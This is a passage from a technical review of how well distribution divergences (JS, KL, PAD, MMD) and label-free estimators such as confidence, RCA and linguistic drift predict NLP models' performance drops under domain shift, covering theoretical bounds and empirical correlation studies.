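| Target | It's good, it's not bad | It's bad, it's not good |

All four reviews contain the same words, so the JS between word frequencies is zero. A model trained on the source could learn to predict the verdict from the last word. It would then be right on every source review and wrong on every target review, even though each sentence means the same thing in both domains. The JS between whole reviews is 1 bit, so this complete drop in accuracy is within the limit.

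In *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2025) included a milder shift of this kind in a benchmark for models that play characters. They rewrote test queries using words from the training queries and built longer conversations by recombining turns from shorter ones. A word-frequency measure could miss much of this shift.

The same inequality can tighten the limit when the source error is known. Marking each text as "right" or "wrong" according to the model's answer is another operation on the texts, so the JS between the source and target error rates cannot exceed the JS between the texts. If a classifier's source error is 10% and the JS between whole texts is 0.05 bits, the target error is between almost 0% and 31%, which is still too wide a range for most decisions.

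### Cases that no unlabelled comparison can settle

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift and a small divergence do not together guarantee a small drop. In their basic example, all source reviews are negative and have an odd number of words, from 1 to 199. All target reviews are positive and have an even number, from 2 to 200. H contains classifiers that compare a review's length with a threshold.

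No length occurs in both domains, so the right answer for a given length never changes, and the shift is a covariate shift. A threshold can tell the domains apart with at most 50.5% accuracy, which gives a PAD of 0.02. Yet a classifier that always outputs "negative" has 0% error on the source and 100% on the target. The Ben-David bound still holds because λ is about 1. The limit from JS also holds, because the domains share no lengths and their JS is therefore 1 bit.

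Now suppose the target reviews are all negative instead. The labelled source text and the unlabelled target text are the same as before, so a learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases. Whatever classifier it produces, the target errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The general theorem is that, for every algorithm and sample size, some labelling of the target produces an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

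A companion theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ do not guarantee success either if the divergence is large. The proof uses a target that consists entirely of a kind of text that is rare in the source. A model's answer on such texts barely affects its source error, so λ is small whichever answer is right, and the source offers no reliable evidence about which it is. A small divergence and a small λ together do guarantee success, and also assuming covariate shift adds nothing.

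The argument applies to forecasting as well as to learning. A forecast computed from labelled source text and unlabelled target text must be the same in both versions of the length example. But the classifier that always predicts "negative" has a target error of 100% in one version and 0% in the other, so the forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. This holds for KL, JS, PAD, MAUVE and any other measure computed from the same text.

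In real reviews, similar wording usually goes with similar opinions, but covariate shift does not include this assumption, and it is hard to test. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that when the possible inputs greatly outnumber the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the source and target samples. Nearly every review is unique, so almost any set of target labels is consistent with covariate shift. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

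Reducing the measured divergence does not reliably reduce the error either. One common way to reduce divergence is to give extra weight to source texts that resemble the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed two tasks with the same source labels and the same unlabelled target text. Reweighting cut the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raised it from nearly zero to 100% in the other.

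### A lower bound from the mix of answers

Some training methods try to make source and target text indistinguishable in a model's internal representation, which would bring PAD* close to zero. Zhao and colleagues proved that this has a cost when the domains have different mixes of answers. For two possible answers and a fixed correct answer to each text, they showed that

source error + target error ≥ ½[√JS(answers) − √JS(representations)]²

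provided that the square root of JS is at least as large for the answers as for the representations.

For Glorot and colleagues' book and cell phone reviews, the JS divergence between the answer distributions is 0.063 bits. If the representations are identically distributed in both domains, Zhao and colleagues' bound implies that a classifier's error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 3.2 percentage points. Direct counting raises that minimum to 25 points, because the classifier must call the same share of reviews negative in both domains, while the true shares differ by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest.

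A representation can also fail when both domains have the same mix of answers. In another of their examples, each source text is a number between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" in the upper half of that range. Each target text is a number between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" in the lower half. A model that answers "yes" between −½ and 1½ is perfect in both domains. If the representation adds 1 to every source number and subtracts 1 from every target number, both domains are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but each number has opposite answers in the two. Any classifier's source and target errors then add up to 100%, so a classifier that makes no errors on the source gets every target text wrong. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly describes a small example in which the training objective is as low as possible but the target error is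 arbitrarily bad. A low PAD* therefore doesn't guarantee a small drop.

Zhao and colleagues saw a related pattern when they trained neural networks to recognise digits across three image datasets with different mixes of digits. Target accuracy rose quickly for about ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. This supports the theory, but because the experiment used images, it doesn't show how large the effect is for text.

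### Recent bounds for language models

Theory published in 2025 and 2026 mostly applies the same ideas to language models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) concerns models that write out reasoning steps, and limits their test error to

training error + 2B · TV + B√[ln(1/δ) / 2n]

where B is the maximum loss and n is the number of training examples. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because the loss lies between 0 and B. For accuracy, with 1,000 examples and δ at 5%, the last term is only 3.9 points. It is so much smaller than the sampling term in the Ben-David bound because the proof treats the model as fixed in advance. Strictly, that requires examples on which the model was not trained.

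*Diffusion Meta-Prompting and Steering for Generalizable Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) compares machine-generated prompts with the collection the generator learned from. Its bound uses KL divergence in place of total variation distance and limits the rise in loss to √(2 · KL) times the maximum loss, with KL in nats. Because KL adds up along a sequence, a divergence of 0.01 bits per word comes to 1 bit for a 100-word prompt. The limit is then 1.18 times the maximum loss, so the bound guarantees nothing.

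Open-ended answers need a different measure of performance. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that answer questions about images. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing the question reduces uncertainty about the answer. Their score is the mutual information between questions and the model's answers, minus the mutual information between questions and reference answers. If the relationships between images, questions and reference answers stay the same, the fall in this score from source to target is at most

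Ĥ[√JS(images) + √JS(questions)] + 8Δ^(1/4)

Ĥ is the largest combined entropy of the model's answer and the reference answer for any input. Δ is an upper limit on the JS divergence between the model's answers and the reference answers, summed over the two domains. Even a Δ of 0.01 makes the last term 2.5. Computing Δ also requires reference answers for the target domain.

Oh and colleagues tested four models on 34 artificial shifts, such as blurred images and typing errors, and 27 natural ones, such as translated questions. Pearson's correlation between the estimated bound and the estimated drop was 0.75 for artificial shifts and 0.57 for natural ones, so a linear fit explains about a third of the variation for natural shifts. The correlations were weaker without the Δ term, which an operator would usually lack.

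Li and colleagues derived a similar bound for role-playing models, with separate JS terms for the user, the character and the conversation. They tested 11 models on 11 shifts and found strong correlations between the bound and the estimated drop. The bound was highest for changes of user, particularly from English-speaking to Chinese-speaking users. They acknowledge that the bound is "not quite tight in theory", so the evidence that it is useful for ranking shifts comes from the measured correlations, not the proof.

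## Correlations between divergence and performance across pairs of domains

Correlation studies measure how much performance models lose between domains. A researcher collects several domains for one task, trains a model on each and tests every model on every domain. With eight domains, this takes eight training runs and gives 64 scores, eight from models tested on their own domain and 56 from models tested on another. The researcher then computes the performance drop and the divergence for each of the 56 ordered pairs and correlates the two lists. A symmetric measure such as JS gives only 28 different values, because the divergence between two domains is the same in both directions.

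### Part-of-speech tagging before neural networks

Van Asch and Daelemans (2010), in *Using Domain Similarity for Performance Estimation*, applied this design to nine subject areas of the British National Corpus, such as arts, leisure and commerce. Their task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They computed six measures from word frequencies, and the Rényi divergence with α = 0.99 fitted best. Across the 72 ordered pairs, its Pearson correlation with accuracy had an absolute value of 0.93 for two machine-learning taggers and 0.91 for a baseline that gives each word its most common tag in the training data. For SVMTool, the most accurate tagger, the 95% prediction intervals around a fitted line extended about 0.8 percentage points either way. Accuracy varied by 4.9 points between the best pair and the worst.

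The set-up favoured high correlations because automatic taggers had labelled the entire corpus, so the models learned to reproduce the output of software that followed the same rules in every domain. When different teams annotate different domains by hand, their rules may differ, which would cause performance drops that word frequencies cannot predict.

Van Asch and Daelemans (2013), in *An analytical approach to similarity measure selection for self-training*, reran the 72 experiments with one of the taggers to compare KL and JS. For each of the nine test domains, they computed r² between divergence and accuracy over the eight possible training domains, then averaged the nine results. They did this to make the comparison fair, because JS stays the same when the training and test domains are swapped, while the accuracy changes.

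| Measure | Average r² with tagging accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rényi, depending on α | 0.083 to 0.987 |
| KL of test text from training text | 0.986 |
| Skew, depending on α | 0.224 to 0.985 |
| Share of test vocabulary missing from training text | 0.874 |
| JS | 0.863 |
| Share of training vocabulary missing from test text | 0.051 |

KL correlated clearly better with performance than JS did here, probably because it mostly measured the share of test words that the tagger had never seen. Van Asch and Daelemans gave each unseen word a training frequency of 2⁻⁵². Their test samples had about 300,000 words, so a word that occurred once had a frequency of about 2⁻¹⁸ and added about 34 bits per occurrence. If 5% of the running words were unseen, they would add roughly 1.7 bits to a KL that ranged from about 2 to 7 bits. A tagger has to guess the tag of an unseen word from context or spelling, so it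 is also likely to tag these words incorrectly.

The Rényi results fit this explanation. With α close to 1, the Rényi divergence depends heavily on the share of test text missing from the training text, and r² was close to its maximum. With α close to 0, it depends on the share of training text missing from the test text, and r² fell to 0.083. Words that occur only in the training text do not hurt the tagger's performance. JS rises with words missing from either text, so only part of it helps predict performance.

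Fixing the test domain also raises the correlations, because the difficulty of the test set then stays the same. The target drop is then a constant minus the accuracy, so these r² values also apply to the target drop. They do not apply to the source drop, which is measured from a different accuracy for each training domain.

Choosing training text for a fixed target is a closely related problem. In *Effective Measures of Domain Similarity for Parsing*, Plank and van Noord (2011) used divergences to select newspaper articles for training a parser, which identifies the grammatical relations between words. With about 300 training sentences, selecting the articles whose word frequencies had the lowest JS divergence from the test article gave 74.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for random selection. With 19,200 sentences, the gain was about half a percentage point.

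The choice of measure mattered little. With 300 sentences, the measures computed on word frequencies gave accuracies between 73.4% and 74.2%. Plank and van Noord left out KL because unseen words make it undefined, but they included the skew divergence with α = 0.99, which is close to KL. The skew divergence scored 74.2%, almost the same as JS.

Measures based on word frequencies also did well in sentiment analysis. According to a survey by Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues, Ponomareva and Thelwall argued in 2012 that researchers should predict the drop rather than the raw score, and found JS effective for this. Ruder and colleagues got their best average accuracy on a mix of tweets and reviews when they trained on the domain closest to the target by JS. Choosing the domain by word embeddings did worse on average, because it sometimes picked domains that used similar words in different ways.

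### Twelve measures on three tasks

Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues tested whether these older measures still worked with neural language models. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on eight domains for part-of-speech tagging, eight for named-entity recognition and five for sentiment analysis. They report 130 transfers in total, although these domains form 132 ordered pairs. For each task, they correlated the source drop with 12 measures.

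Three of the measures are new here. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of embeddings into another. CORAL compares how the embedding dimensions vary together in each domain. Vocabulary overlap is the share of the target's vocabulary that also occurs in the source, so its correlation with the performance drop should be negative.

| Measure | Tagging | Named entities | Sentiment |
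|---|---|---|---|
| JS | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| KL | 0.394 | 0.384 | 0.715 |
| Rényi, α = 0.99 | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |
| PAD | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Wasserstein | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
| MMD, energy kernel | 0.244 | 0.447 | 0.521 |
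| MMD, Laplacian kernel | 0.389 | 0.273 | 0.623 |
| CORAL | 0.349 | 0.484 | 0.267 |
| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

No single measure correlated best with performance drops on all three tasks. PAD was best on tagging, MMD with a rational quadratic kernel on named entity recognition, and Rényi on sentiment analysis. JS had the strongest average correlation across the tasks, at 0.53, followed by KL and Rényi at 0.50, vocabulary overlap at 0.49 and PAD at 0.48. Cosine distance, which researchers often use to compare texts, barely predicted performance drops on two of the three tasks.

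The paper does not specify the type of correlation. If these are Pearson correlations, JS accounts for about 17% of the variation in source drops for tagging, 23% for named entities and 50% for sentiment.

The results give little reason to prefer JS to KL for accuracy. Their correlations with performance are within 0.013 of each other on tagging and sentiment, and JS is clearly ahead only on named entities, by 0.10. If JS and KL had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, this gap would be about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance, even if all 56 pairs counted as independent observations. KL did better by a wider margin in Van Asch and Daelemans' tagging experiments, where the test domain was fixed.

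Measures computed on embeddings did not reliably beat word counts, and MMD's results also depended on the kernel. Its correlation on named entities was 0.221 with one kernel and 0.495 with another. An operator would have to choose a kernel without knowing which one suited the task. Vocabulary overlap requires no such choice and did better than KL on tagging and named entities, which suggests that unseen words still mattered.

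### How well a symmetric measure could do

A symmetric measure gives the same forecast for both directions of a pair, so at best it can match the average of the two drops. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues published the score for every pair, so this limit can be calculated. For named entities, differences between the two directions of a pair make up 70% of the variation in source drops. A symmetric measure can therefore account for at most 30% of the variation, which limits its Pearson correlation to 0.54. JS reached 0.484, so its modest correlation on this task comes mainly from the asymmetry of the drops, and a better symmetric measure could improve on it only slightly.

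The source drop is the target drop plus the in-domain difference, and the in-domain difference changes sign when the two domains swap places. A symmetric measure does not change, so over all ordered pairs its covariance with the in-domain difference is exactly zero. It must then have the same covariance with the source drop as with the target drop. The two correlations can differ only because the drops have different spreads:

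correlation with target drop = correlation with source drop × (σ of source drops / σ of target drops)

For named entities, the standard deviations are 17.3 and 12.6 points, so JS has a correlation of 0.484 × 17.3/12.6 = 0.66 with the target drop.

| Correlation | Tagging | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS with source drop, as reported | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Highest possible for a symmetric measure | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
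| JS with target drop | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| In-domain difference with source drop | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The last three rows are calculated from the published scores and assume Pearson correlations. The tagging figures exclude weblogs because the published scores for the model trained on weblogs are almost identical to those for the model trained on Yahoo! answers, apparently because of a copying error. Most sentiment scores are rounded to whole percentages, which could explain why the reported correlation slightly exceeds the calculated maximum.

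JS predicts the target drop noticeably better, accounting for about 25% of the variation in tagging, 44% in named entities and 60% in sentiment. These experiments are therefore somewhat more useful to an operator deciding whether to label target text than the published correlations suggest.

The in-domain difference correlates with the source drop more strongly than JS does on tagging and named entities, and about as strongly on sentiment. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because even unrelated scores with equal spread would give 0.5. The correlation on tagging is only slightly higher than that. An operator without target labels cannot calculate the in-domain difference, because it includes the score of a model trained on the target.

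### Few domains, many pairs

The 20 sentiment pairs come from only five domains: four categories of Amazon product and a set of movie reviews. The movie reviews are harder, with an in-domain score of 82.5 compared with 91 to 94 for the products. The average source drop is 15.8 points when the target is movie reviews and 4.5 points for all other pairs. A variable that records only whether the target is movie reviews has a correlation of about 0.88 with the source drop, higher than any of the 12 measures. A variable that records whether either domain is movie reviews, which is symmetric like JS, has a correlation of about 0.58.

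The JS correlation of 0.709 therefore depends heavily on one unusual domain. The correlation is good evidence that JS separates movie reviews from product reviews, but weaker evidence that it would correctly rank transfers among the products. The tagging results have a similar pattern. Models trained on LINES or ParTUT, which are separate from the English Web Treebank that supplied the web genres, had an average source drop of 6.3 points, compared with 2.3 for the others (again excluding weblogs). Differences in annotation between the collections could explain part of this gap.

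Pairs that share a domain are not independent observations. In a study with five domains, each transfer shares its source model with three others and its test set with another three. One bad training run therefore changes four performance drops together, as does one test set with many ambiguous texts. Twenty independent pairs with a correlation of 0.709 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.88, but the real uncertainty is probably greater, because the results contain much less information than 20 separate experiments would.

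A permutation test called the Mantel test can allow for this. The analyst leaves the table of drops unchanged, shuffles the domain names in the table of divergences, and recomputes the correlation. Repeating this shows how often chance gives a correlation as high as the real one. Five domains have only 120 possible orders, so the smallest p-value is 1/120, or about 0.8%. Eight domains have 40,320 orders, which allows a much more sensitive test. For forecasting, adding new domains is more useful than training more models on the same ones.

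The datasets may also not be separate domains. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues concluded this from their silhouette scores, which were mostly near or below zero. They suggest that divergences reliably indicate the performance drop when datasets are different domains, and that other factors, such as a different mix of labels, may interfere when they are not. Their results are consistent with this, since JS separated the sentiment datasets best and correlations were also highest there. But three tasks are too few to establish the pattern, and the movie reviews could account for both results.

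Plank and van Noord found the same problem in the *Wall Street Journal* collection, which parser researchers had long treated as one domain although it contains letters, witty pieces and short verse as well as news. When they chose training articles by human labels for genre or topic, the parser did little better than when they chose articles at random. Automatic measures did significantly better than either kind of label. A dataset's name may therefore be a poor guide to what its texts have in common. A single divergence between two mixed collections also averages over very similar and very different texts, and the errors may be concentrated in the very different ones.

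### Seven tasks and both kinds of drop

Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven tasks, each with five or six domains. They fine-tuned 12 models, from DistilBERT to the 737-million-parameter T5-Large, and prompted nine larger ones, including GPT-4. Every domain in a task had the same amount of training text. In the classification tasks, every domain also had the same mix of labels, so differences in label mix could not interfere. They computed JS from the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding stop words, as Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues had done. For each model, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between JS and each kind of drop, and averaged the results over models.

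The results for fine-tuned models were:

| Task | Average JS | Average drop, points | JS with source drop | JS with target drop | In-domain difference with source drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.23 | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Natural language inference | 0.32 | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 0.27 | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Question answering | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
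| Question generation | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Summarisation | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Title generation | 0.18 | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Aspect-based sentiment analysis identifies the opinion about each feature of a product, such as its battery or screen.

JS correlated substantially with the source drop only in the two sentiment tasks. In the other five, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.09, so ranking transfers by JS would have been little better than ranking them at random. The high sentiment figure from Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues therefore seems to reflect something specific to sentiment analysis or its usual datasets. Opinion words and product features vary with the subject, which could make sentiment analysis unusually sensitive to vocabulary.

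The correlation with the target drop was higher than the correlation with the source drop in all seven tasks. This is expected for symmetric measures, because source drops had the greater standard deviation in every task. In question generation, it was 2.29 points for source drops and 0.46 for target drops. However, the relation between standard deviation and correlation is exact only for Pearson's correlation, and it does not fully explain the results. In sentiment analysis, the standard deviations were 3.62 points for source drops and 3.33 for target drops. This difference would make a Pearson correlation only about 9% higher for target drops, but the rank correlation was 0.73 for target drops and 0.43 for source drops.

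Calderon and colleagues also proved that source drops vary more than target drops exactly when the transferred model's score has a higher covariance with the target model's in-domain score than with the source model's. In that case, performance after a transfer depends more on how hard the target domain is than on how well the model did in its source domain. In their experiments with fine-tuned models, the transferred score's rank correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.95 with the target's in-domain score and from −0.28 to 0.31 with the source's.

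They conclude that performance in a new domain is hard to predict without some information about that domain, such as a small labelled sample. JS cannot replace that sample because it is not systematically related to which of two domains is harder.

The table also shows that the same JS value can correspond to very different performance drops in different tasks. Aspect-based sentiment and question generation both had an average JS of 0.27, but the average drop was 23 points in aspect-based sentiment and less than a fifth of a point in question generation. Natural language inference had the highest average JS but only a moderate drop. Points are not strictly comparable across all tasks, because some use F1, which combines precision and recall, and others use BERTScore, which compares generated text with a reference through embeddings. But question answering and aspect-based sentiment both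 use F1, and question answering had a higher JS with less than a thirtieth of the drop, so a line fitted to one of these tasks would predict drops in the other very poorly.

Some correlations are low partly because the performance drops are small. In question generation, for example, random variation between training runs could easily hide any relation with JS. An operator would also lose little by ignoring the shift there. Correlations tended to be higher where the average drop was larger, which is where a forecast would be most useful.

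### From fine-tuned to prompted models

Calderon and colleagues prompted models with four worked examples, either from the test domain or from another one. These examples count as the source. Across the seven tasks, the average correlation between JS divergence and the source drop ranged from −0.04 to 0.20, and the average correlation with the target drop ranged from −0.08 to 0.26.

These figures are weak evidence that JS is unrelated to the drop in prompted models. To limit costs, the researchers used only three domains per task, which give six ordered pairs but only three distinct JS values. They used 200 test texts per domain, so the standard error is about 2 points for a score near 90% and about 3 points for the difference between scores on two test sets. The average drops ranged from 0.13 to 3.4 points, mostly within this noise. The target drop is less noisy because it compares two prompts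 on the same texts.

There was also little reason to expect a strong relation, because JS compared whole domains, while the prompts contained only four examples from the source domain and the models' parameters did not change. A model may learn from four book reviews what kind of answer to give without learning much about books. The pretraining text probably has much more influence on what such a model can do, but this comparison did not measure that influence.

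The older correlations are a poor guide to current language models. Many of the early taggers' errors probably came from unseen words, but current models use subword tokens and are pretrained on text that contains nearly all common vocabulary. Performance drops also tend to shrink as models improve. In the sentiment task, the average drop was 3.45 points across all the fine-tuned models but 2.11 for DeBERTa-Large, one of the biggest. When drops are smaller, noise makes up more of their variation, so correlations fall even if the underlying relation stays the same.

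Newer models can still show moderate correlations. Oh and colleagues found them in 2025 in models that answer questions about images, but their predictor also needed reference answers for the target.

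## Tests of predicting the drop without labels

To test whether divergence can forecast an unknown drop, rather than only correlate with known ones, researchers set one domain aside, fit a regression on the others and compare its prediction with the true drop. Suppose the retailer's book-review classifier loses 2 points on film reviews, 5 on music reviews and 8 on kitchen reviews, at divergences of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. A line through these points rises by 7.5 points per unit of divergence. If camera reviews have a divergence of 1.6, the predicted drop is 6.5 points. If the true drop is 10 points, the forecast is off by 3.5.

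The mean absolute error is the average size of such misses. It should be compared with the error of a baseline, and a natural one ignores the divergence and always guesses the average drop of the labelled domains (5 points here). Some studies test only whether forecasts rank unseen domains correctly by drop.

### Six statistics on reviews and part-of-speech tags

Elsahar and Gallé ran such a test in 2019 on two tasks. For sentiment analysis, they used all 506 ordered pairs of 23 review domains, 21 from Amazon and the other two from Yelp and IMDB. Each domain supplied 10,000 reviews for training and 1,000 for testing. For part-of-speech tagging, they used eight English domains of about 4,000 sentences each, which gave 56 pairs. Their models were recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one used in today's language models.

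They fitted a separate line for each source model because the relation between a statistic and the drop varied with the source domain. Separate lines also make symmetric statistics such as PAD more useful. For any two domains, PAD is the same whichever domain is the source, but each source model has its own line, so the two predicted drops can differ.

PAD and PAD*, one of three families of statistics, measure how well a classifier can tell source text from target text, using either the text itself (PAD) or the task model's last hidden layer (PAD*). The other two families use the task model's answers on target text.

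**Reverse classification accuracy (RCA)** tests whether a model's answers are good enough to train another model. Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, applied the idea to programs that mark out regions in medical images. They trained a second program on the first one's output for a new image, then tested it on images with reference markings. They reasoned that if the output was good, the second program should do well on at least some of those images. For text, the steps are:

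1. Train a classifier on labelled book reviews.
2. Use it to label the camera reviews.
3. Train a second classifier on the camera reviews with those labels.
4. Test both on held-out book reviews, and subtract the second score from the first.

If the first classifier scores 90 and the second scores 80, RCA is 10 points. Part of this loss would occur without any shift, because the second classifier is trained on the first one's labels, including its mistakes. RCA* corrects for this with a third classifier, trained on held-out book reviews that the first one has labelled. If the third classifier scores 87 on the test reviews, RCA* is 87 − 80 = 7 points.

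RCA can miss concept shift. Suppose a classifier trained on film reviews treats "unpredictable" as praise in car reviews. The second classifier learns the same mistake, but the final test doesn't reveal it because the word is praise in film reviews.

**Confidence** is the probability that a classifier gives to its chosen answer. Elsahar and Gallé subtracted the average confidence on target text from the average on source text. Neural networks' probabilities often don't match their actual accuracy, so Elsahar and Gallé also tried temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 88% without scaling and 73% with T = 2. They chose T to fit labelled source text, so it may not suit the target text.

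| Error of the forecast drop, points | Sentiment, mean | Sentiment, largest | Tagging, mean | Tagging, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average drop | 5.20 | 12.77 | 1.06 | 1.67 |
| PAD | 2.51 | 8.16 | 1.24 | 1.70 |
| PAD* | 2.15 | 4.64 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| RCA | 2.88 | 7.17 | 1.08 | 1.58 |
| RCA* | 2.92 | 7.42 | 1.05 | 1.42 |
| Fall in confidence | 2.85 | 8.86 | 0.89 | 1.75 |
| Fall in calibrated confidence | 2.67 | 8.13 | 1.12 | 1.83 |
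| All six together | 2.22 | 5.02 | 1.03 | 1.78 |

For sentiment, every statistic cut the baseline's error by more than 40%, and PAD* cut it by almost 60%. For tagging, PAD, RCA and calibrated confidence did worse than the baseline, although the paper's text describes all the statistics as significant improvements. Even PAD* beat the baseline by less than 0.2 points, because the drops varied so little that there wasn't much to predict.

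The largest errors are probably averages over groups of forecasts. For PAD* in tagging, the largest error is 0.99 points and the mean is 0.89. Those figures would be very unlikely for 56 separate forecasts, because some would be almost exactly right by luck. Single forecasts may therefore have missed by more than the table suggests.

An operator could also estimate accuracy by labelling a small random sample of text from each new domain. If the true accuracy is about 85%, a sample of 175 reviews gives an estimate that misses by about 2.15 points on average, the same as PAD* did in this test. A sample of 30 does as well as always guessing the average drop.

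Fitting the regression requires labelled domains. When Elsahar and Gallé fitted it on random subsets of domains, the error fell as they added more, and they judged three enough for acceptable forecasts. With test sets of 1,000 reviews, three domains require 3,000 labels. If an operator has to pay for these, the method saves labels only when it covers at least 18 new domains.

When Elsahar and Gallé added their source and target markers to the reviews, PAD was the same for every pair, so the regression could not use it to predict differences in the drop, and its error equalled the baseline's, at 4.35 points. PAD* did slightly worse, at 4.60, though it did badly only when the task model had few layers. RCA had an error of 3.63 points, and the two confidence measures did best, at 2.88 and 2.81, probably because the markers had little effect on the task model's confidence.

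These experiments did not include KL or JS, so they don't show how accurately a word-frequency divergence would forecast the same drops.

### Estimates from confidence alone

Later methods convert confidence into an accuracy estimate without a regression, so they need labels only from the source:

- Average confidence uses the mean confidence on target text as the estimate.
- Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the fall in mean confidence from the source accuracy.
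- Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) introduced, sets a threshold so that the share of source texts below it equals the source error. The share of target texts below the same threshold is the estimated target error.

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on book reviews, the source domain, and its mean confidence is 93% on book reviews and 87% on camera reviews. Average confidence estimates its accuracy on camera reviews at 87%, and DoC estimates it at 90 − (93 − 87) = 84%. If 10% of book reviews and 18% of camera reviews have a confidence below 0.7, ATC gives 100 − 18 = 82%. The appendix of *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) prints the DoC formula with the sign reversed, which would raise the estimate when confidence falls.

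The main method in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) estimates target accuracy from agreement between models instead of confidence. Across many models, source accuracy and target accuracy often lie close to a straight line. When they do, the paper explains, the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer on the source and on the target lie on a line with the same slope and intercept. An analyst can find this line without target labels, then use it to convert source accuracy into an estimate of target accuracy.

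Methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence fail when the model is confidently wrong. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on models that translate questions into database queries. DoC's estimates were off by 15.9 points on average and ATC's by 17.7, and both methods tended to overestimate accuracy.

The probabilities of the tokens a language model generates can serve as its confidence. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Average token log-probability had an AUC of 0.68 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and 0.78 on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. A classifier trained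 on embeddings of MMLU-Pro questions scored 0.66 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.55 on TriviaQA, because it had learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro question were easy, which helped little with different questions.

Predicting the drop without labels is harder for long answers. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), confidence measures that needed no training performed close to chance on long-form text from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

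### Vocabulary, structure and meaning

Many operators have labels for only one domain, so they can't fit a regression across several. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, avoided this problem by measuring how far each text was from the training set. They fitted a logistic regression on the source test set to estimate, from a text's distance, the probability that the model would be right about it. They then averaged these probabilities over the target texts to predict the model's accuracy on them.

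They split the distance, which they call drift, into three parts:

- Vocabulary drift is the cross-entropy of the text's content words, such as nouns and verbs, under their frequencies in the training set. It is similar to UCE but ignores words such as "the".
- Structural drift replaces each word with its part of speech and measures how improbable the resulting sequence is, given the sequences of five tags in the training set.
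- Semantic drift compares embeddings of the same word in the text and in the training set. It can detect that "unpredictable" is used differently of films and cars.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 43 categories of Amazon reviews, on Amazon reviews from single years between 2001 and 2015, and on five domains of natural language inference. When they trained a model on reviews from one year, they tested it only on reviews from later years. The table gives the root mean square error of each forecast, which gives more weight to large misses, as a percentage of the error from assuming no drop.

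| Forecast | Product categories | Later years | Language inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS of each text from the training set | 98 | 106 | 119 |
| Cross-entropy of all tokens | 71 | 97 | 97 |
| Vocabulary drift alone | 52 | 106 | 82 |
| All three drifts | 52 | 85 | 81 |
| Distance between fine-tuned embeddings | 82 | 237 | 142 |
| Always guess the average drop | 70 | 94 | 85 |

The guess in the last row is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations of the drops. The three drifts together beat it clearly for product categories and narrowly for the other two datasets, without the labels from other domains that the guess requires. But the drops were small, so assuming no drop gave errors of only about 1.5, 0.6 and 3.4 points on the three datasets. The drifts reduced these to about 0.8, 0.5 and 2.8.

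The poor results for JS are only weak evidence of how well it works between whole collections. One review contains only a tiny fraction of the words in a large training set, so the JS between them is high whatever the review's subject and depends heavily on the review's length.

Distances between fine-tuned embeddings were the best at ranking individual target texts, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.83, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for the three drifts. But they gave some of the worst accuracy forecasts. When a model trained on telephone conversations was tested on fiction, its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 84.1%. Forecasts of the new accuracy from the embedding distances were off by 7.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the three drifts. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend embedding distances for flagging doubtful texts, but not for estimating accuracy.

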